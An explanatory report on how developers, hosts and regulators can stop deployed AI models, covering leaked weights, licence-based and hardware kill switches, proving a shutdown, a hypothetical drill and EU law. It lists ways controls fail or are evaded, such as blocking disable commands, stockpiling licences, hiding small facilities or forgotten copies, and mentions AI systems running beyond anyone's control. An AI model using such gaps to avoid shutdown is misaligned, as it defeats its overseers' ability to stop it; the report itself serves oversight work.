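In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later. The team apologised on Hugging Face and said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required check for abusive output. But several people had already downloaded and reposted the weights, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, which concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet. Of the three versions, Microsoft still controlled only the 70-billion-parameter one, which it had announced but not yet posted.

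OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, had one of the copies. It put WizardLM-2 online almost as quickly as Microsoft withdrew it, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model that Microsoft had adapted. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22b*, the company invited readers to try the model and reported its own results from the missing toxicity test.

Taking down the download page stops new downloads from the official source but does not affect copies people already have. It is worth doing in the first minutes, when few people have the file. It also breaks any software that automatically fetches the model from that page.

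Ending a licence affects only users who want to stay licensed. Microsoft released WizardLM-2 under the Apache licence, which gives irrevocable copyright permission to anyone who keeps its terms, so Microsoft could not withdraw that permission. Some developers, such as Meta, write stricter licences. If a user breaks the terms of the Llama licence and Meta ends the agreement, the user must delete their copies. A bank would probably comply, but Meta has no way to contact users it can't identify, and nobody keeps activation records for downloaded files.

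Asking hosts to delete copies works best with large platforms and cloud companies, which have legal departments and reputations to protect. A host can find exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes that are the same for identical files. However, people often convert a model to run on different hardware, which changes the hash. Names are unreliable too, as in the case of OctoAI's label, even though OctoAI wasn't trying to hide anything.

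0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a post on an anonymous website, reports a similar case from 2026, in which Microsoft took down the pages for a set of small image models but converted copies stayed online. Nobody else appears to have confirmed this, and the post gives no reason for the removal.

These measures, like a cap on requests, still help when the harm depends on volume, because most people will switch to another model once this one becomes hard to find. But if the model can help somebody build a weapon, the developer should assume that a copy survives.

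Stolen weights are harder still to trace, because the thief has no reason to publish them and the developer may not know about the theft. Hosts are likely to cooperate if they find a stolen copy, since it is plainly illegal. The main technical protection is to encrypt the stored weights before any theft occurs, so that a thief who takes the file also needs the key.

### Four ways to stop a distant device

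The scheduling agent's tablets accepted software changes only through a cable and had no remote stop. The software firm could add one in any of four ways before delivering the next batch.

The simplest method is a remote disable command. The firm sends a signed message, and the tablet checks the signature and shuts down its copy of the model. This takes seconds if the tablet is online. A tablet that is switched off won't receive the command until somebody turns it on. An owner who wants to keep the model can also block the message with a firewall. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable remote off switch for AI chips, because the owner ultimately controls which messages reach them.

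An expiring licence gives the owner a reason to stay in contact with the firm. The tablet runs only while its licence is valid, and an owner who blocks the firm's messages also blocks the renewal. The firm can therefore stop the tablet by not renewing the licence.

A location check tests whether a device is where it should be. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the device a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the device is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the device seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, therefore describes this method as much harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. A failed check stops the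 device only if the maker has programmed the device to restrict itself in response.

The fourth way is to require attestation before releasing a key. The firm delivers the model in encrypted form, and its server sends the key only to an approved tablet running approved software. Refusing the key prevents the next start, but a tablet that has already loaded the model can keep using it until it restarts. The firm should therefore also give each key an expiry time.

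| Method | Connectivity it needs | Tamper resistance it needs | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disable command | A connection when the firm sends the command | The owner can't remove the program that obeys it | Which devices to address |
| Expiring licence | Occasional contact, which may be by hand | The owner can't alter the clock or meter, or reuse a licence | Which device each licence is for |
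| Location check | A fast connection to a nearby landmark | The owner can't copy the device's identity key to another machine | Where each device should be |
| Attestation before key release | A connection whenever the model loads | The owner can't forge the attestation or copy the unlocked weights | Which devices may receive the key |

Targeted shutdown by any of these methods depends on activation records, which can also reveal fraud. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central register of chips, so a regulator would notice if a chip that should be in Singapore failed to respond to a landmark server there.

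### Petrie's licence for AI chips

In January 2024, the American policy research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a study by Kulp and colleagues of controls built into chips. It looked for measures that would let the United States exempt some AI chips from export controls. One was offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it has a current licence. Another was the "fixed set", which lets chips exchange data at high speed only within a small group. A fixed set would hinder anyone assembling smuggled chips into a supercomputer, but it wouldn't stop a chip from running.

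Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest form of offline licensing that might run on existing chips. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. When the chip starts, it checks that:

- the licence names this chip,
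- its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used,
- the allowance is reasonable, and
- the signature is the regulator's.

The chip then records the number, adds the allowance to a meter and counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip checks for another licence and does not compute until it finds one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such a chip, the licence would last just under seven days.

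The chip never has to go online. The operator of a disconnected data centre could email a list of its chips to the regulator and carry the licences in by hand. Because the chip counts cycles, it also doesn't rely on a calendar, which the owner might set back. But a licence without a date stays valid until it is used, so an owner could stockpile licences and keep running chips long after the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that the regulator demand signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before granting new ones.

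The design needs chips that reject altered firmware (the built-in software that starts the chip), block the installation of older versions, and have some memory the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's public documentation suggested that its H100 chip had all three features. Petrie estimated that a robust version of the design would take about six months to develop, and that a firmware update could bring it to existing chips within a year.

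A chip's memory may limit how short its licences can be. The most secure place to record used licences is a set of fuses that the chip burns permanently, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses would last more than eight years with 30-day licences but only 100 days with one-day licences. A chip without such memory could ask the regulator for permission every time it starts, but it would need a connection or someone to carry the messages.

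An owner with the right equipment could also open the chip and tamper with its meter. Kulp and colleagues proposed comparing several meters to make this harder. Petrie accepts that new firmware can't prevent physical attacks but thinks they would be expensive and difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That would be good enough against a smuggler who wants to fill a data centre, but it offers less protection against a government that needs only a few dozen chips.

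Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue valid licences for every chip. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators. This would make theft harder, but it would also let any one of them block a renewal, unless a majority of signatures were enough.

### Choosing the length of a licence

Suppose each hospital tablet has a 30-day licence and requests a new one when 10 days remain. The new licence runs for 30 days from the day the server issues it, so a tablet normally renews every 20 days.

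If the firm decides to stop a tablet just after it has renewed its licence, the tablet keeps running for 30 days. If the firm decides just before the next renewal, the tablet keeps running for 10 days. The average is 20 days if the decision is equally likely to fall on any day. If the licence server breaks down, a tablet that was about to renew lasts 10 days, so 10 days is the longest outage every tablet is sure to survive.

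More generally, suppose a licence lasts L days and the device renews it when r days remain. The run-on time, which is how long the device keeps working after the firm stops renewing its licence, is then between r and L days, and every device keeps working through a server outage of up to r days. These two minimums are equal because a device that gets no reply behaves the same way whether the firm has refused to renew its licence or the server is broken.

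The table shows what a three-day outage would do under different licences, assuming that the tablets' renewals are spread evenly over time.

| Licence | Renewal when | Run-on time after refusal | Outage every tablet survives | Effect of a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 days remain | 20 to 30 days | 20 days | None |
| 30 days | 10 days remain | 10 to 30 days | 10 days | None |
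| 7 days | 2 days remain | 2 to 7 days | 2 days | A fifth of the tablets stop, for up to a day |
| 1 day | 8 hours remain | 8 to 24 hours | 8 hours | Every tablet stops, for 48 to 64 hours |

A shorter licence stops a bad tablet sooner but also stops good tablets more often. With a one-day licence, an attack on the licence server would shut down every tablet by the next day.

The firm can stop most tablets sooner by adding a disable command. To stop a tablet, the server sends it a signed refusal, which takes effect immediately. Most owners won't block the message, so most tablets stop within minutes, and only those that are offline or whose owners interfere run until their licences expire. The firm can then issue longer licences, because it needs the expiry only for these cases. With a disable command, a 30-day licence seems reasonable for the scheduler, since clerks can check bookings in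 the meantime, but it would be much too long for a model that could help attack a power grid.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed a sturdier version of these controls called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It encloses an AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which has access to all data passing between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can check whether work follows the rules, block work that doesn't, and encrypt the chip's output.

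If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer be authenticated as a trusted chip. The maker may also design it to burn fuses that destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This partly addresses the worry about hackers, since someone who took over the licence system could halt the chips but not destroy them.

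A flexHEG could require a licence for everything the chip does or only for large training runs. It could also block the chip unless its firmware was updated regularly, for example every three months. Withholding the update would then stop the chip within three months. A flexHEG could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them. This would protect a model that never left such chips, but it wouldn't prevent people from using weights that had already been published.

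Owners may not want to buy a chip that a regulator can turn off completely. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest something like a bill of rights, a baseline set of permitted uses that continue after the licence expires, such as work on a small cluster or running a particular model with particular safeguards. But the regulator could not reliably correct a mistake in this baseline, so if a permitted model later proved dangerous, the chips could go on running it indefinitely.

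Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are still at an early stage. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider retrofitting existing chips as well as building new ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel to reduce risks sooner.

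Even a perfect flexHEG would govern only the most powerful systems. Petrie and colleagues accept that people will always have some unrestricted computers, and that controlling small computations is practically futile. This kind of switch therefore couldn't shut down a model running on a laptop, as many open-weight models can.

### The dispute over switches in chips

The political argument began with a proposal much like Petrie's. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, planned a bill to track exported AI chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which other lawmakers introduced that May and Foster co-sponsors, includes only the tracking.

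China reacted before either measure became law. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits, contained a backdoor. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, according to The Decoder.

Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no kill switches and should have none. He argued that a built-in switch is a permanent flaw that the owner can't control and a hacker could exploit, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. He distinguished such a switch from services for finding or wiping a lost phone, which are optional software under the owner's control.

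A location check is not a kill switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argues that location features would create weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund answer that chips already send their operators data about temperature and power use, and that prototypes of location checks run on H100 chips.

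Reber's security argument is strong against an off switch. An attacker who took control of a licence server could stop hospitals, banks and laboratories at once, and splitting the signing key among several regulators wouldn't help if the attacker only had to keep the server offline. The argument is much weaker against a location check, because an attacker who broke into that system might learn or falsify where chips are but could not turn them off. His comparison with phones also has a weakness, because a control that owners can remove is safe for them but won't stop them from smuggling chips.

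Smuggling is the main reason for wanting location checks on AI chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The office that enforces export controls has too few staff to follow chips through many countries and companies, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says location checks could also help honest owners prove more cheaply that their chips had not moved.

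Nvidia replied in October 2026 that the known diversion was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia was comparing detected smuggling with China's total capacity, so its reply doesn't rebut an estimate that includes undetected smuggling.

Opponents also fear losing customers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, says that Congress put satellites under strict export rules in 1998 and that foreign manufacturers then advertised satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite precedent is a fair warning, and China's questions about the H20 show that even a proposal can reduce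 trust. But Huawei's growth came before any tracking requirement, so limits on sales, which the article also opposes, are a likelier cause.

It is now hard to argue that tracking chips is technically impossible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking software.

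That software, Fleet Intelligence, already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations, it can also use attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program only reads this data, so it can help an inspector find a missing chip but can't shut it down. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be.

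The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final version, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act would probably soon become law.

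The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of tracking for exported advanced chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March text, which allows up to a year for this and accepts periodic inspections as one way to comply. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who expects an inspection can hide the evidence. That seems right, and a check by signal would be harder to evade. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found signal checks to be the cheapest option, according to Infobae.

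None of this would let anyone turn off a diverted chip. Next year, Foster plans to propose a bill that would allow such shutdowns by requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate. Until such a bill passes and chipmakers comply, the United States may learn that a chip is in the wrong country but have no technical way to stop it.

### When a device loses contact

The designer of any of these controls has to decide what a device does when it receives no signal. It can either keep running (fail open) or stop (fail closed). David Leppik, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), noted that if a Chinese data centre blocked outside connections, remote management technology would either do nothing or disable the chip.

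If a device fails open, meaning it keeps running when it loses its connection, the owner can keep it running against the maker's wishes by unplugging the network cable. If it fails closed and stops instead, an accidental disconnection can shut it down, and so can an attacker who jams the connection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favours failing closed for powerful AI chips, which would disable themselves if they couldn't confirm that they were authorised. It presents this as a way to reduce smuggling, without claiming perfect security.

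Failing closed, where a device stops if it loses contact, is harder to justify for medical devices. Suppose a thousand insulin pumps that use an AI model to adjust doses have gone silent. The maker wants to stop one because its model is faulty, but the other 999 just have bad connections. Failing closed does less harm overall only if letting the faulty pump run is more than 999 times as bad as stopping a healthy one. For data-centre chips, silence may be better evidence of wrongdoing. If one silent chip in five belonged to a smuggler, failing closed would do less harm as long as letting that chip run was more than four times as bad as stopping a legitimate one.

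The maker can change this calculation by giving the pump a safe fallback. If contact is lost for too long, the model could stop while the pump sounds an alarm and continues with a fixed dose that a doctor has set. Losing the model would then be an inconvenience for most patients, so the maker could choose to have the model fail closed. The pump itself should never stop just because a licence server is down.

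A self-driving car needs separate rules for losing its signal and for receiving an order to stop. Stopping dead whenever it lost its signal would be dangerous in a tunnel, so the car could instead finish the journey and not start another until it has renewed its licence. But if the maker has ordered the car to stop because it is running red lights, it should pull over at the first safe place.

An expiring licence combines the two approaches, because the device fails open until the licence runs out and fails closed afterwards. The time allowed without contact should be longer than any ordinary outage, but for some devices a period that long would delay a shutdown too much to be useful. A defibrillator with an AI model that reads heart rhythms might hang on a station wall for a year without a connection and then have to work immediately. Its maker should install a conventional rhythm-reading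 program that needs no licence, so that refusing to renew the licence stops the model but leaves the defibrillator working.

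## Testing the shutdown path and proving that it worked

If the maker of that defibrillator refuses to renew its licence, somebody still has to visit the station to check that the model has stopped. Copies in the cloud are easier to check if somebody knows they exist. In July, OpenAI's staff reported that a whole family of models was off, but they could confirm this only for the versions they knew about, and another version was still running.

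### Three levels of proof

A company that announces a shutdown may be making any of three claims. The easiest to prove is that somebody carried out the order. The host's log might show that an engineer cancelled the software firm's credential at 21:40. But the scheduling agent may have kept working on an unexpired token, so the log doesn't show that the agent stopped.

A stronger claim is that no listed copy is running. To prove it, somebody has to check every entry on the map of the deployment. Checking all 50 entries on a map would not detect an unlisted 51st copy that an engineer made for a test and forgot.

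The strongest claim about a shutdown is that no copy of the system exists, either running or stored where somebody could start it later. Proving this directly would mean searching every disk in the world that could hold the weights. A developer can come close to proof only if it has always kept the weights encrypted and has decrypted them only on machines it can account for, because any other copy is then useless without the key.

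For the hospital's scheduler, it is usually enough to prove that no listed copy is running and that the hospital has cancelled the agent's credentials. A model that can help design a pathogen requires stronger proof, because a single forgotten copy could still help someone design one.

### Looking for unlisted copies

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider how authorities might find an AI system running outside anyone's control by tracing its internet address, or by using watermarks and text detectors to recognise its output. But if copies are running on home computers or a network of hijacked machines, finding them all could be "effectively impossible". They suggest research into last resorts for such cases, such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid, which would do too much damage to use in an ordinary shutdown.

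Newer research on international AI agreements examines how small a hidden facility must be to escape inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that known facilities can always be stopped reliably, if necessary by cutting power to the whole building. Hidden facilities are the weak point because satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

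A satellite search could not confirm that a model is gone, because a single copy of a large model can often run on one server with eight chips. That is less than a thousandth of the size that satellites reliably detect.

A developer can estimate how many copies its list has missed with a method that biologists use to count the fish in a lake. Suppose the developer lists 50 copies. The hosts search their systems without seeing the list and find 40 copies, 36 of which are on it. The hosts found 72% of the listed copies. If they are equally good at finding unlisted ones, their 40 are 72% of the total, so there are about 56 copies. The developer and the hosts have found 54 between them, which leaves about two that nobody has found. The estimate will be too low if some copies are hard for everyone to find, and it can't account for a copy that a thief keeps at home.

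### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it shows | Who could fake it | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test requests that should fail | One account can't reach the model by one route | The host, by blocking only the tester | Nobody's, if the tester has an ordinary account |
| Host logs | Which commands ran, and when each copy last answered | The host, or anyone with administrator access | The host |
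| Billing and power data | Whether someone is paying for the computers, and whether they are busy | The host, or whoever controls the meter | The host, its landlord or the electricity company |
| Attestation | What software a particular machine is running | Someone who has extracted the chip's secret keys | The host and the chipmaker |
| Key destruction | Nobody can unlock the encrypted copies | Anyone who secretly kept the key or an unencrypted copy | Everyone who held the key |
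| On-site inspection | The machines in one building are off or disconnected | The owner, by moving machines elsewhere beforehand | The owner, and the government if the site is abroad |

Sending test requests is the least expensive way to collect evidence, and the easiest for an outsider. The tester should use several accounts in several regions so that the host can't easily recognise the tests. The requests should go straight to the API, because the software firm's program might answer with a substitute model and make a successful shutdown look like a failure.

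A host could alter its own logs, but it would have more trouble making them match another company's. If the host's log shows the last answer at 21:52 and the software firm's log shows one arriving at 22:10, at least one log is wrong or another copy of the system sent the later answer. Power data is less useful in the cloud, where a host quickly gives idle chips to other customers, so the building uses as much electricity as before. It is good evidence only when everything in the building should be off.

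Attestation could in principle show an outsider which model produced a particular answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Amazon's Bedrock nor Google's Vertex AI offers such proof to customers who use a model through the API, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document it. According to the paper, a regulator could require it within two or three years, because the cloud companies already have much of the underlying technology. But proving that a model is off would require every machine on the list to attest that it is running something else, and this check would miss any copy running on a machine that isn't on the list.

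Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record the time and a hash of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. An inspector could later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. If the operator had secretly kept a model running, it couldn't explain the traffic containing the model's answers. The method covers only a data centre with the recorder installed, and the paper excludes undeclared computers from its scope.

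Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections of data centres as ready to use, but say that controls built into chips lack even working prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says inspection is possible now, but that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. A host could switch the model back on after the inspectors left. Governments that don't trust each other's monitoring could disconnect their chips while the other side's inspectors watch, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), but they would lose everything useful those chips do. That loss rules out disconnection for the scheduler, which shares its data centre with thousands of other customers.

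Failed test requests and matching logs from the host and the software firm are probably enough to show that the scheduler has shut down. A government that needs to know whether a rival has shut down a dangerous model should insist on inspection, and even then should assume that a copy may exist elsewhere.

### Keeping evidence without allowing a restart

After a shutdown, investigators may need the weights to run the model again and reproduce the fault, and they need the logs to find everyone it harmed. But anyone who obtains the weights can restart the model, so destroying them is safer if the model is dangerous enough.

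Destruction is most useful when the developer can account for every copy. If people have already downloaded the weights, deleting the developer's copy deprives investigators of it and leaves the other copies running. A mistaken deletion also can't be undone, so in most cases the developer should keep one sealed copy and delete the rest. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) supports this approach. It treats containment as urgent, allows the system to survive while contained, and leaves final neutralisation until later.

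OpenAI did something similar in July. It moved the saved versions of the research model to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. The company has not published any outside check that the removal was complete.

Logs may contain patients' names or working credentials, so even though logs can't restart a model, the sealed evidence should be stored where no agent can read it. Investigators should run the preserved model only on a machine with no network connection.

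Splitting the key prevents any party from opening the sealed copy alone. The developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among itself, the host and an independent investigator, so that any two of them can recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets one other point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 4 at each step, the parties hold 11, 15 and 19. The parties with 11 and 15 can see that the line rises by 4 and work back to 7. One party alone can't find the key, because lines of every slope pass through its point.

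With a two-of-three split, the evidence survives if one party loses its share. But two dishonest parties could restart the model, so a more dangerous model might need four shares out of five. After the investigation, the parties can make the sealed copy unreadable by deleting two of the three shares. They can't prove that they kept no duplicates, though, for the same reason that a developer can't prove that no copy of its model exists.

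Sealing the weights won't prevent a restart if a working copy remains in a backup. A host might restore the backup months later, after an unrelated failure, and bring the model back. The host should remove the weights from its backups or mark them as blocked. It should also repeat the test requests after an hour, a day and a week, and whenever it restores a backup.

Somebody also has to decide what may run again. After the July attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models wherever research runs could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then examined each workload separately before allowing it to resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This is slower than restarting everything together, but it makes a forgotten copy less likely to come back unnoticed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)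 adds that the company is introducing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. It would be sensible to give these powers to different people, so that someone under deadline pressure can't reverse a shutdown alone.

### Published drills

No laboratory, host or government institute appears to have published the results of a drill in which a developer, its hosts and its deployers shut down a model together.

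The closest evidence of a shutdown test is a survey answer from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. Z.ai said that it had held at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the previous 12 months and could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025). It gave no results, and a company that runs a drill alone doesn't learn whether its hosts would respond to a shutdown request. OpenAI said that it could rapidly roll back its models globally, according to the institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), but this is a claim about capability, not a test. Nvidia's safety framework also describes regular safety drills, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

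Other tests cover only part of the path. *ShutdownMod* (2026) checks whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop mid-task. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, and that MuleSoft says its stop orders hold even if the agent tries to evade them. Neither would show whether a host can find every copy of a model.

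*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies, compute providers and government agencies hold regular tabletop simulations, in which staff talk through an emergency. These are cheap and will reveal problems such as a missing phone number. The participants should also practise shutting down running systems, to find problems that discussion won't reveal, such as a batch job that takes three hours to end.

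### A drill for the scheduler

In this hypothetical drill, the developer prepares a harmless test version of the scheduling model and gives it invented patients to handle. It runs in 50 listed deployments, with 30 at Host A, 14 at Host B and 6 on hospital tablets. Another 200 test accounts use a different version that should stay on. The organisers also plant four copies that aren't on the list, to see whether anyone finds them.

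The drill begins with a warning rather than a shutdown order, because deciding to stop also needs practice. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* points out that no clear thresholds exist for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. In the drill, the hospital reports that three urgent scans have moved to the back of the queue, and the developer has to decide whether this justifies a shutdown. For comparison, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so even if responders meet its 30-minute rule, an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

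Each party then carries out its part of the shutdown. Deployers disable the affected applications and AI providers isolate the model, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests. For the scorecard, the organisers start timing when the developer decides to stop the model.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach each party | 15 minutes | Host A 6 minutes, software firm 9, hospital 12, Host B 34 | No |
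| Listed deployments stopped within an hour | 90% | 47 of 50 (94%) | Yes |
| Longest run-on time | 4 hours | 26 hours | No |
| Harmless accounts cut off | No more than 1% | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | Yes |
| Planted copies found within a day | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | No |
| Copies restarted within a week | None | None | Yes |

Three deployments shut down late, and the participants must meet every mark to pass, so they fail. Two were batch jobs at Host B that ended after three hours. The third was on a tablet in a basement clinic with no signal, and it ran until a clerk carried the tablet upstairs the next day.

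The 94% result shows that the participants could stop most of the deployments on their list within an hour on that day. Six of the 47 deployments that were stopped handled only batch jobs, so the organisers couldn't send them test requests and had to rely on Host B's logs. The organisers confirmed the other 41 themselves, which is 82% of the list.

The test result doesn't establish that 94% of the model's activity stopped. If the two batch jobs did 30% of all the work, at least 30% could have continued after the first hour. The result also excludes copies that aren't on the list. The participants missed two of the four planted copies, and if forgotten copies are about as hard to find, they would miss roughly half of those too. Four copies are too few for a precise estimate, but missing two is enough to show that the search needs improvement.

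The next shutdown could also go much worse, because deployments at the same host tend to fail together. If nobody at Host B had answered the phone, all 14 of its deployments would have kept running. With the tablet still offline, only 35 of the 50 deployments (70%) would have shut down. That is below the range of about 84% to 98% for the true success rate that a result of 47 out of 50 would support if each deployment failed independently.

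A 90% pass mark is reasonable for a scheduler, because clerks can check its bookings while the last copies stop. For a model that could help attack a power grid, the pass mark should be all 50, so the same 94% would be a failure. The developer should choose the pass mark before the drill, so that the result can't influence the choice.

After the drill, Host B needs an emergency number that someone answers and a way to end batch jobs early. The basement tablet needs a short-lived licence or a better connection. The review should avoid blaming individuals, since an engineer who expects punishment may not mention the copy he forgot. Once the participants have fixed the faults, they should repeat the drill and publish both scorecards, without details that would help an attacker, so that other hospitals can see how long a shutdown takes.

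## What the law requires of developers, hosts and deployers

At the end of 2026, the law would require fairly little of each participant in that drill if the emergency were real. The European Union has detailed rules on stopping AI systems, but most of them take effect in December 2027 or later. California requires developers to report dangerous incidents, and New York soon will. Congress is considering several bills that would require an off switch.

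### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most of its shutdown duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to control an electricity supply or sort emergency patients. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly.

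The Act assigns duties by role. In the hospital example, the software firm is the provider of the AI system because it sells the scheduler under its own name, and the hospital is the deployer. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, one with many uses. The high-risk rules would apply to the scheduler if it set the order in which doctors saw emergency patients, but probably not if it only rescheduled routine scans.

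If the scheduler is high-risk, Article 14 requires the software firm to give the hospital's staff a stop button, or something similar, that halts the scheduler in a safe state. The safe state matters for an agent because stopping it halfway through rescheduling a scan could leave a patient with two appointments or none. The button only has to stop that hospital's scheduler, not the model or the agents at the other seventy-nine hospitals.

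Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The firm must therefore keep the logs on its server, and the hospital must keep those in its own systems. Neither has to obtain the host's records, and the Act doesn't require the host to keep any. The Act also doesn't require the logs to share an identifier, so all the companies could comply and still be unable to trace a moved scan to one request.

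Article 20 comes closest to a general duty to shut down. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. Withdrawal only stops further supply, so a provider that wants to end existing use has to disable or recall the system. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also investigate and tell the authorities.

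The hospital, as deployer, has a separate duty under Article 26. If it has reason to think that using the scheduler as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the firm and the regulator without undue delay. It can't wait for the firm to agree that something is wrong, and this is the right rule because the hospital sees the harm first.

### Whether EU law obliges a host to act

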